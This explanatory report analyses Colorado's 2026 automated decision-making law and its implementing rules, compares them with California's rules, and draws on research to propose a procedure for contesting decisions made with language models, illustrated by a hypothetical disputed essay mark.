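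### The end of the 2024 Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was meant to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems in decisions about things like jobs and loans. The legislature tried for two years and three sessions to amend it (Mondaq, 2026). A 2025 bill delayed the act to its last start date, June 30, 2026 (Braidwood, 2026).

In April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to challenge the Act, and the court paused enforcement. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the pause lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Both it and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) treat the pause as covering the replacement law too, although the order predates that law. If they are right, applicants could gain rights in January that nobody can yet enforce.

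The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, took 13 days from introduction to the governor's signature on May 14. The House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the legislature dropped companies' duty of reasonable care and the requirements to assess their systems' impact and run risk-management programmes. The new law concentrates on what a company must do for a person after a bad result.

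### What counts as influencing a decision

The law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It expressly excludes content moderation, so it does not help users whose posts a platform removes.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer's duties depend on whether its software *materially influences* the decision. The output must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", meaning more than a trivial factor. It must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. An applicant would find it very hard to prove that the output affected the outcome, because she would have to know what the recruiter would have decided without the score.

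The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, wrote rules to address such questions. It filed a draft on August 11, 2026, and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) confirms that the department has since adopted a revised version. Staney dates the adoption to November 19 and says the rules were not yet final in early December.

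Under the adopted rules, a score, rank or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided also reviewed substantial other information, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

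An October draft tied the presumption partly to whether the decision agreed with the software. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. He has a point, because a good recruiter and a good model will often choose the same person independently. A better test is whether the recruiter saw the score, since people in hiring experiments tended to follow the recommendations they saw.

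An employer that rebuts the presumption owes the applicant nothing under this law. A person may have considered her application carefully, but she cannot verify that, and she may never learn that there was a score.

### A model that only summarises

If an employer's model writes a paragraph about each applicant but gives no score, two exclusions might apply. The first covers any tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The second covers systems that summarise information for a human reviewer, unless they also produce a score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the result.

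On one reading, the law does not apply to this model, because the model only presents information and the recruiter decides. Seyfarth describes the exclusion similarly. Under that reading, the applicant would get no notice and no explanation of the decision, even if the model's paragraph had left out the job that qualified her.

On the other reading, the model does more than summarise, because it has to select what is relevant to turn a four-page CV into a paragraph. Talenteria's summary put one candidate's relevant legal experience at under three years, which is also an inference about her. If the recruiter reads nothing else, a sentence like that can affect the outcome as much as a score.

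As worded, the law probably covers a summary that measures the applicant against the job's requirements, but not one that only repeats facts from the CV. That leaves a serious gap, because an omission from a summary can lose someone an interview as surely as a low score can. It also gives employers a reason to switch off the scores and keep the summaries. A Colorado benefits agency with a system like Nevada's might similarly argue that its model only drafts rulings, although a draft that proposes a result looks much like a recommendation.

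### A rejected applicant's timetable

Suppose a model scores an application for a job in Denver, a recruiter glances at the score, and the employer rejects the applicant on February 1, 2027. The applicant hears about her rights on the last permitted day and makes her requests immediately. The statute sets the 30-day limit for the employer's account of the decision. The later deadlines of 10, 15 and 45 days come from the adopted rules as Staney describes them.

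| Date | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Before using the model | Give notice that it uses such a tool; a prominent link near the application form is enough |
| March 3 | Describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain her rights |
| March 13 | Confirm that it has received her request for human review |
| March 18 | Answer her request for more information about the tool and her data |
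| April 17 | Finish the human review |

The review could therefore end 75 days after the rejection, and the statute doesn't require the employer to keep the job open. It could end a month sooner if she asked for it on the day of the rejection, but the notice near the application form doesn't have to mention that right. Federal credit-reporting law, if it applied, would let her see the report before the employer turned her down.

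On request, the employer must give her the tool's name, developer and version number, if it has them. This is more than a European platform has to tell a user whose post it removes. Employers must also keep records for three years. The statute suggests including version numbers and change logs, but it doesn't mention prompts, which are also necessary to rerun the tool. An employer that withholds something as a trade secret only has to tell her so, whereas in the EU an authority or court would examine the material.

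The statute requires a description of the decision and of the tool's role, but it doesn't expressly require reasons. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), the August draft rules did require "the principal reasons for the outcome." In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the draft rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can usefully object to it.

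The Act seems to cover applicants who live outside Colorado. It includes any individual whom a company doing business in Colorado is evaluating for an opportunity there, which should cover someone in Utah who applies for a job in Denver. The law firm Littler, however, reads the Act as excluding applicants who live out of state.

### Correcting the record and getting a review

The applicant can have "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" personal data corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can have her law degree added if the employer's record omits it, but she can't have the model's score of 5.5 out of 10 corrected if it was based on an accurate record. The statement that she has under three years of relevant experience is harder to classify, because the number of years is a fact but which of them were relevant is partly an opinion.

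Under the October draft, an applicant could at least see her score, because the draft counted scores and ranks as personal data that the employer must disclose on request. Crenshaw objected that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. An applicant would learn very little from one score, although a group that sent in many test applications could learn a good deal. However, such testing might also expose inconsistent scores.

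Correcting the record doesn't by itself oblige the employer to decide again. For that, the applicant must ask for *meaningful human review*. The statute defines this as review by somebody with "authority to approve, modify, or override" the decision who meets four further conditions:

- The reviewer considers "relevant, available primary evidence", which presumably means the CV itself and not just a summary of it.
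- The reviewer has training in conducting such reviews.
- The reviewer "does not default to the system output".
- The reviewer has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

This definition is far more specific than the "human intervention" in Article 22 of the GDPR, although it doesn't mention time. The adopted rules also forbid using AI to assist in the review, so an employer can't pass the objection to a second model. But the definition doesn't require hiding the score from the reviewer. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether a reviewer who agreed with the score had considered the evidence or just defaulted to the score.

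The employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 50 of 1,000 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the employer would need 25 hours, which is hard to call unreasonable. If all 1,000 asked, it would need 500 hours. The August draft of the rules listed factors for deciding when a review is commercially reasonable, so the final wording could matter a lot to people who apply for popular jobs.

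### Who can enforce the law

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the law creates no new right for an applicant to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court, unless the violation can't be fixed or the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that ignored a request for review might fix the violation by holding the review two months later.

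The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. One applicant's ignored request is unlikely to qualify. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year on the cases brought and the chances given to fix violations, but not on how many people asked for a review or how many decisions changed.

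Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the Act may help them. It states that a tool's developer and the employer using it can both be liable for unlawful discrimination under state law, and the court divides the fault between them. Mobley had to argue in court that a supplier like Workday could be liable at all. Under the Act, a developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended or provided for. The Act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

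### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's have no minimum size. California regulates only software that replaces human decision-making, so a business falls outside its rules if someone who understands the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

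California's rules therefore wouldn't apply to an employer whose recruiter carefully weighs a score against the CV. In Colorado, the same employer would still have to rebut the presumption. If the recruiter only glanced at the score, the employer probably couldn't avoid California's rules or rebut Colorado's presumption.

Where California's rules apply, they can give people more. A business must tell people in advance how the system works, and must either let them opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. After the decision, people can ask what the system's output was and how the system produced it. But a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess whether someone can do a job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant has no easy way to check whether the tool meets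 those conditions.

### Arguments over the new law

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) favourably describes the state as having turned its attention from the technology to its effects on people. This reading has some merit. An impact assessment in a company's files does little for an applicant whose record is wrong, but a correction and a second look might get her an interview.

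Business groups accept much of the law but object to the rules and the timetable. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups at the October hearing complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, and for an estimate of what they would cost businesses. He also argued that the October draft's requirement to name every source of personal data, down to individual data brokers, goes beyond the statute. The complaint about time is fair, since the department adopted the rules only 43 days before they take effect. But companies have known the main duties since May, and the chance to fix violations should protect those that make honest mistakes.

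Consumer and privacy groups think the rules are too weak. In October, EPIC, a privacy research centre, called the draft a positive step, but it and two other groups warned that several provisions would let companies evade responsibility.

Losing the anti-discrimination duties may matter more than any detail of the rules. A reviewer who rereads one application can't see that a model favours one group over another, because such bias appears only across many applications. Colorado still requires developers to tell employers about known risks, but a developer that never tests for bias may have none to report.

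## What a reliable procedure for contesting needs

Colorado's law describes in detail who should review a decision, but not what should persuade the reviewer to change it. People who object need to know what evidence can change the decision, and they need a way to get it while the result still matters.

### Why an odd explanation doesn't prove a wrong decision

Common methods of explaining an automated decision alter a person's details slightly and record how the result changes. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. *LIME* fits a simple formula to the model's results for similar cases, which shows whether each fact raised or lowered the estimate. An *anchor* is a set of facts that almost always leads to the same decision, whatever the person's other details.

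The results can look absurd. In a demonstration on German loan data, a model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. The researchers had chosen a poor model, which was right 68% of the time, when approving everybody would have been right about 70%. A larger loan is normally harder to repay, so one of the two decisions must have been wrong, but it may have been the approval of 1,382 rather than the refusal of 1,344.

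In a simplified example adapted from one of the paper's proofs, a bank wants to approve everyone whose true chance of repaying is above 0.5, but its faulty model approves everyone whose chance is between 0.25 and 0.75.

| True chance of repaying | Model's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.74 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | Refuse | Approve |

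The applicant at 0.20 learns that the model would have approved a very similar applicant at 0.26, and the applicant at 0.80 learns the same about one at 0.74. Both can fairly complain of inconsistency, but only the applicant at 0.80 should have got the loan. LIME gives even weaker grounds for complaint, because an estimate can move in the wrong direction without any nearby decision being wrong.

This kind of evidence would be very easy to find against a model evaluator. Changing only the form of a résumé can change a model's choice, so many applicants near a cut-off could produce a slightly different résumé that the model would accept, whether or not they deserved an interview.

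### When a counterfactual is enough

A counterfactual is much stronger evidence if the detail that changes is one the decision maker had no right to use. Huang and Grote give the example of an applicant who would have been offered an interview if he had been white. The employer wronged him by letting race affect the result at all, so he doesn't have to show that he was the best candidate, or even that race was the main reason for his rejection. Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical grounds like this aside, so the two papers are compatible.

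Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. "If you had had a PhD, you would have got the job" may be true, but it doesn't help someone who suspects discrimination. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can choose harmless ones. Checking all the suspicious ones means testing characteristics together as well as separately, because a model might reject a candidate who differed only in race or only in sex, yet accept one who differed in both. With n characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five.

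Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people run a limited number of their own queries on the model, with help from a case worker. They discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose personality test results counted against him when he applied for service jobs. A case worker might have suggested a query to test whether a better result would have got him an interview. Behm would still have needed to show that his condition explained the result and didn't affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point.

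Two risks justify the limit on questions. Someone who can question a model freely may reconstruct it or extract private information from it. People can also learn how to present themselves next time, and Huang and Grote warn that this mostly helps those who are already privileged. An employer could reduce the second risk by accepting only tests that correct a fact or change a forbidden characteristic, and refusing to score improved versions of the résumé. With a language model, each test would also need several runs.

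*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues for a similar right to test decisions without going to court. The paper collects 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved disputes, challengers with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. This is weak evidence that access helps challengers win. Stewart acknowledges that the cases that reach court are not typical, and one researcher did all the coding. Where access was unclear, the researcher counted it as partial if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which is easier for people with a good case, whatever their access.

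All six disputes with online platforms failed despite full access to the evidence, because US law shields platforms from this kind of liability. A reliable procedure therefore also needs rules that recognise the complaint.

### Disagreement among equally good set-ups

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversal. The least familiar is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give different answers about the same person. When that happens, the institution has no good reason to prefer the answer it happened to get.

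Suppose ten equally good models judge an applicant, and three accept her while seven refuse. If she should be accepted, seven are wrong. If she should be refused, three are wrong. At least three in ten are therefore wrong, whatever the right answer is:

share of models that are wrong ≥ min(share that accept, share that refuse)

The right-hand side can never exceed 50%, so disagreement alone can't show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right, only that it had a weak basis. A weak basis is a strong reason for a review, but it justifies a reversal only if the institution has agreed to give people the benefit of the doubt. When all ten models agree, the formula gives zero, but they may still be wrong because they share the same errors, as the models that marked the university assignments largely did.

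The theory covers models trained to give yes-or-no answers. Such models can differ because of choices as arbitrary as the random numbers used in training. A university that rents a language model doesn't train it, but makes comparable choices when it picks the model, the prompt and the settings. Applying the argument to prompts is an inference, but a reasonable one if the prompts are equally good. In the experiment by Corsi and colleagues, GPT's accuracy varied little between prompts, so a university could treat most of them as equally good. Gemini's accuracy varied much more, so a student shouldn't be able to rely on a First that Gemini gave under one of its worst prompts.

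Somebody also has to choose the prompts before seeing the disputed essay. Otherwise the university could pick prompts that confirmed its mark, or the student could keep rewording the instructions until she got a First. Freiesleben and colleagues want a random sample of good models, drawn without regard to the person's details. Very small samples can miss disagreement. If a fifth of all reasonable prompts would give her a First, a random sample of three would include none of those prompts 51% of the time, and a sample of ten would include none 11% of the time.

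The researchers concede that training many equally good models could be expensive. With prompts, the university only has to send the essay to the model ten more times. Checking the prompts against work that staff have already marked costs more, but a university needs some marked work anyway to know whether its marking software is any good.

### Wrong facts and neglected evidence

The second kind of evidence is a factual error that changed the result. If a claimant proves her true income and the model would have approved her on that figure, the agency must either reverse its decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest letting people test a limited number of corrected inputs for this purpose.

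The argument assumes that the model decides correctly once it has the right facts, which is a strong assumption for a language model. A corrected sentence may also be longer or better written, which could raise the score by itself. A fair test would change as few words as possible and run the model several times on each version. Even if the result stays the same, the error may have mattered, because the model may have ignored a fact that a careful person would have weighed.

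An essay contains few facts about its author, but the model may have received the wrong input. A page could be missing, or the prompt could contain the rubric for another assignment.

The third kind is relevant evidence that the system never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce her drafts, handwritten notes or the essay's version history. The paper proves that a decision maker who uses additional evidence perfectly makes no more mistakes on average than one who ignores it. A conventional program usually has no place to enter a version history, whereas a language model can read it. But language models often give way to confident objections that have no merit, so they don't use evidence perfectly, as the proof requires, and a person should weigh the new evidence.

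Knowing which evidence matters can take expertise. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient named Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The pattern may hold for most vegans, but not for him. To argue this, he has to know why the prediction depended on his diet and how his illness affects his iron levels.

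An institution would need time to consider everything that people submit. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decision maker can't support people in contesting its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them at all. That argument is persuasive for welfare payments and degree results, but less so for decisions about billions of product listings and posts, most of which matter far less to the people affected.

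### Fixed rules and open standards

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies laws on contesting decisions along two axes. The first is how much the law settles in advance. In the definitions quoted in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, a *contestation rule* fixes details such as notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint, while a *contestation standard* states only that people may contest a decision and leaves the details to whoever applies it. The second axis is whether the law provides only a process or also gives people grounds on which to win.

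Existing laws can be found in all four groups, although the fit is rough and the placing here is an inference.

| | Mainly a process | A process with grounds for winning |
|---|---|---|
| **Details fixed in advance** | Colorado's human review, with its deadlines | US credit reports: the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything wrong or unverifiable |
| **Details left open** | GDPR Article 22: a right to human intervention and to contest | EU content moderation: the platform must reverse an unfounded removal "without undue delay" |

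Fixed rules are easier to use and enforce than open standards, because anybody can see whether a deadline has passed. But an institution can satisfy them with a form letter sent on the last day. An open standard can fit both a loan decision and an essay grade, but in practice the institution often decides what the standard requires. Colorado's law has this weakness despite its deadlines, since an employer must offer the review only when doing so is "commercially reasonable".

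The law could sensibly set fixed rules for the records, the notice, the deadlines and the reviewer's powers, since these can be much the same for every dispute. It could then list the grounds for a challenge, including the three kinds of evidence and the use of a forbidden characteristic, and leave the reviewer to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

### Turning a policy into arguments that people can challenge

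A successful objection usually changes only the objector's own result. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* presents ArgEval, a system designed to apply corrections to later cases as well.

A language model first reads the written policy and lists the possible decisions. For each decision, it writes arguments for and against, and gives every argument a weight between 0 and 1 and a condition for when it applies. When a case arrives, the model only extracts the facts. Conventional software then drops the arguments whose conditions aren't met and combines the rest with a fixed formula. In the simplest version, the supporting arguments, with weights s₁, s₂ and so on, have a combined strength of

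S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

The opposing arguments have a combined strength A, calculated in the same way. The decision starts from a base score b, usually 0.5, and moves up or down:

- If S is greater than A, score = b + (1 − b)(S − A).
- If A is greater than S, score = b − b(A − S).

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses such a system for hardship payments and approves claims that score above 0.5. A claimant has lost her job, which has a weight of 0.6, and has a young child, which has a weight of 0.5. Together these give S = 0.8. Her savings count against her with a weight of 0.9, so her score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the agency refuses the claim.

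She could object in two ways. If she proves that the savings belong to her sister, the opposing argument disappears and her score rises to 0.9, but nobody else's result changes. Or she could argue that the written policy doesn't justify giving savings so much weight. If the agency agrees and lowers the weight to 0.6, her score becomes 0.6, and every later claimant with savings benefits too.

The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines, 360 invented patients and nine treatments, and compared ArgEval's advice with answers from a set of rules that a cancer specialist had helped to write and review. The scoring was lenient because a borderline score could match two different answers. ArgEval matched 44% to 88% of the answers, depending on the set-up, while the same language models matched 86% to 88% when asked directly.

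They then took a version that matched 80.1% and corrected its advice for one patient. It had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, both unsuitable, above a suitable drug. The researchers adjusted the weights of the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract. The share of matches across all patients rose to 87.8%, almost exactly what the same language model achieved when asked directly. ArgEval thus let the researchers correct mistakes for all patients without being less accurate than asking the model directly.

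This is a promising result from a single example. The researchers made the corrections themselves and knew the right answers, while a claimant would have little idea what weight to ask for. ArgEval's explanation is faithful to the calculation, but a language model still chose the arguments and weights and extracted the facts. Part of the original mistake came from these steps, because the model had not applied the general reasons against surgery to a tumour in the patient's thalamus.

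A correction that helps one claimant could also harm others, so an agency should try it on past cases before adopting it. The method works better for benefit rules than for essays, because no list of weighted conditions captures what makes an argument original.

### Scoring how contestable a system is

An institution might want a single number for how well people can contest its decisions. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a score from 0 to 1 based on eight properties:

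score = Σ weight × (points received ÷ maximum points)

Explainability has the largest weight, 0.30. Openness to objections has 0.12, and ease of objecting has 0.07. The other weights cover traceability, safeguards, adaptation after objections, audits and the quality of explanations.

The paper's main example is a hospital system that checks chest X-rays for disease. It scores 0.551, even though patients have no formal appeal and the hospital doesn't tell them they have a right to contest the result. A system with no points for openness or ease but full points for everything else would score 0.81, although nobody could use it to contest anything.

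The score is flawed because it adds the properties together, which lets good records make up for a missing appeal. A person has to get through every step in turn. If 80% of people with a good case get through each of five steps, only about 33% reach the end (0.8⁵). The questionnaire behind the score is useful as a checklist, but an institution would learn more by finding its worst step. The assessments are also subjective, as Moreira and colleagues acknowledge, and the institution fills in the questionnaire about itself.

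### The steps of a procedure

The table sets out a procedure for contesting a language model's judgment. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, and some parts have more support than others.

| Step | What the institution does | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Keeps the input as the model received it, the prompt, the model version, the settings and the full output | A proposal for prompts; some laws require other records |
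| Notice | Tells the person that a model judged them and how to object | Required by several laws |
| Reasons | Gives the criteria, every ground for the result and access to the record | Experiments on benefit letters show that naming every ground helps |
| Rescoring | Runs several prompts that it chose beforehand | Experiments show that wording changes results, but not that rescoring finds the wrong ones |
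| Independent reading | Has a person judge the work before seeing the score, then read the objection | Experiments on how earlier scores influence people and models, mostly outside appeals |
| Reply | Answers the objection with reasons by a deadline | Common in law |
| Remedy | Changes the result while it still matters | Common in law, though often too late |
| Like cases | Looks for the same fault in other people's records | A few examples, such as the rescored essays in Massachusetts |

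Each record should be kept at least until the time for objecting and any later appeal has passed. By then, the supplier may have withdrawn the model. A university could require continued access in its contract, or use a downloadable model and keep a copy. If the model is still lost, running a newer one would not reproduce the decision. It would be fairest for the university to disregard the machine's mark and have a person mark the essay afresh. Automatically deciding for the student would go too far, since the loss of the model is not evidence that her mark was wrong.

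A supplier may object that its prompt or model is a trade secret. Testing avoids much of this problem because the person contesting the judgment sees only how results change. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives could handle the tests in high-risk fields. For a general model that anybody can rent, the prompt is probably the main secret, and an independent reviewer could read it in confidence. But a student can't argue that the instructions misstated the published criteria if nobody on her side is allowed to see them, so universities should normally disclose their marking prompts.

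### One essay through the procedure

The numbers in this example are invented. A university uses a language model to mark 300 psychology essays. On June 1 a student gets a 68. The next mark the university allows is 72, the lowest First. The university notifies her that a model marked the essay and that she has 14 days to object, free of charge.

She opens the record and finds that the software that converted her file dropped her essay's main table, which compared six studies, before the essay reached the model. The model's comments include criticism of her for not comparing the studies. She objects on June 5 and points to the missing table.

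The university first reruns the original model and prompt five times on each version of the essay. Without the table, the essay gets 68 every time. With it, the essay gets 72 three times and 68 twice. So the missing table probably mattered, but the corrected essay doesn't reliably get a First.

The university then marks the complete essay with ten prompts, which it chose in the spring after finding them about equally accurate on work that staff had marked. Four give 72 and six give 68, so at least four of the prompts put the essay in the wrong class. The university shouldn't decide the mark by majority, because models of this kind tend to mark strong work too low and all ten prompts may share that fault. The split is a good reason to have people read the essay.

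How many people should read a contested essay? Suppose each lecturer gives a First to 70% of the borderline essays that deserve one and to 30% of those that don't, and that different lecturers make unrelated mistakes.

| Rule for awarding a First | Deserving essays that get one | Undeserving essays that get one | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lecturer gives a First | 70% | 30% | 1 |
| Two lecturers both give a First | 49% | 9% | 1 or 2 |
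| Two out of three lecturers give a First | 78% | 22% | 2 or 3 |

Requiring two lecturers to agree prevents most undeserved Firsts, but it also rejects the appeals of half the students who are right. A majority of three makes both errors less often than a single lecturer does. The third lecturer reads the essay only when the first two disagree, which happens 42% of the time, so an appeal takes 2.42 readings on average.

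The first lecturer gives the student's essay 72, the second 68 and a third 72. None of them sees the machine's mark before deciding. They then read her objection and the model's comments, and none changes their mark. On June 22 the university replies that the essay now has a 72. It explains that the original mark was based on an incomplete file and describes how the essay meets the criteria for a First. Her degree result isn't due until July 10, so the new mark counts toward it.

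The university also checks the other 299 records and finds 40 with missing tables. It reruns those essays with the tables restored, and lecturers read the 12 whose degree class changes in any run. Most of these students had not objected, and some could not have known that anything was wrong. The university can make this check only because it kept the text that the model received, not just the files that students submitted.

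Suppose the university marks 10,000 essays a year, 5% of students object and each reading takes 20 minutes. The appeals would need about 400 hours of reading, while marking every essay by hand would take about 3,300 hours, so the university would still save most of that time. If more than about 41% of students objected, the appeals would take longer than having a lecturer mark every essay once, and the university would have good reason to stop using the model.

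The university could use the ten prompts to decide which essays to read first. It should not save time by rejecting objections whenever all ten confirmed the original mark, because that would turn away the students whose work every prompt misjudged in the same way.

### Appeals that exist only for show

An institution could copy all these steps and still change almost nothing. Stewart describes two ways this can happen. An appeal may have no criteria for success, so the reviewer can reject anything, or a successful appeal may not lead to a correction. A credit bureau might admit an error but leave the record unchanged.

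Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people will find a second look credible only if the timetable is public, the reviewers have access to what they need, and the remedy can change the rules as well as the result. To show the limits of such a procedure, the paper points to Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. The board may make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't explain why a company should hold so much power over public speech. Similarly, a more accurate mark won't satisfy a student who thinks that no machine should mark her work.

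A university could test its appeals procedure by planting cases, since the share of appeals that succeed doesn't show whether the right ones do. Each year it could take 40 old essays whose marks several lecturers had agreed on, lower 20 of the marks by one class, and submit all 40 with plausible objections. The reviewers would not know which appeals were tests. If they corrected 15 of the 20 lowered marks and raised only 3 of the 20 correct ones, students would have good reason to trust the procedure. If they raised ten of each, half the appeals would succeed, but the reviewers would be doing no better than chance.
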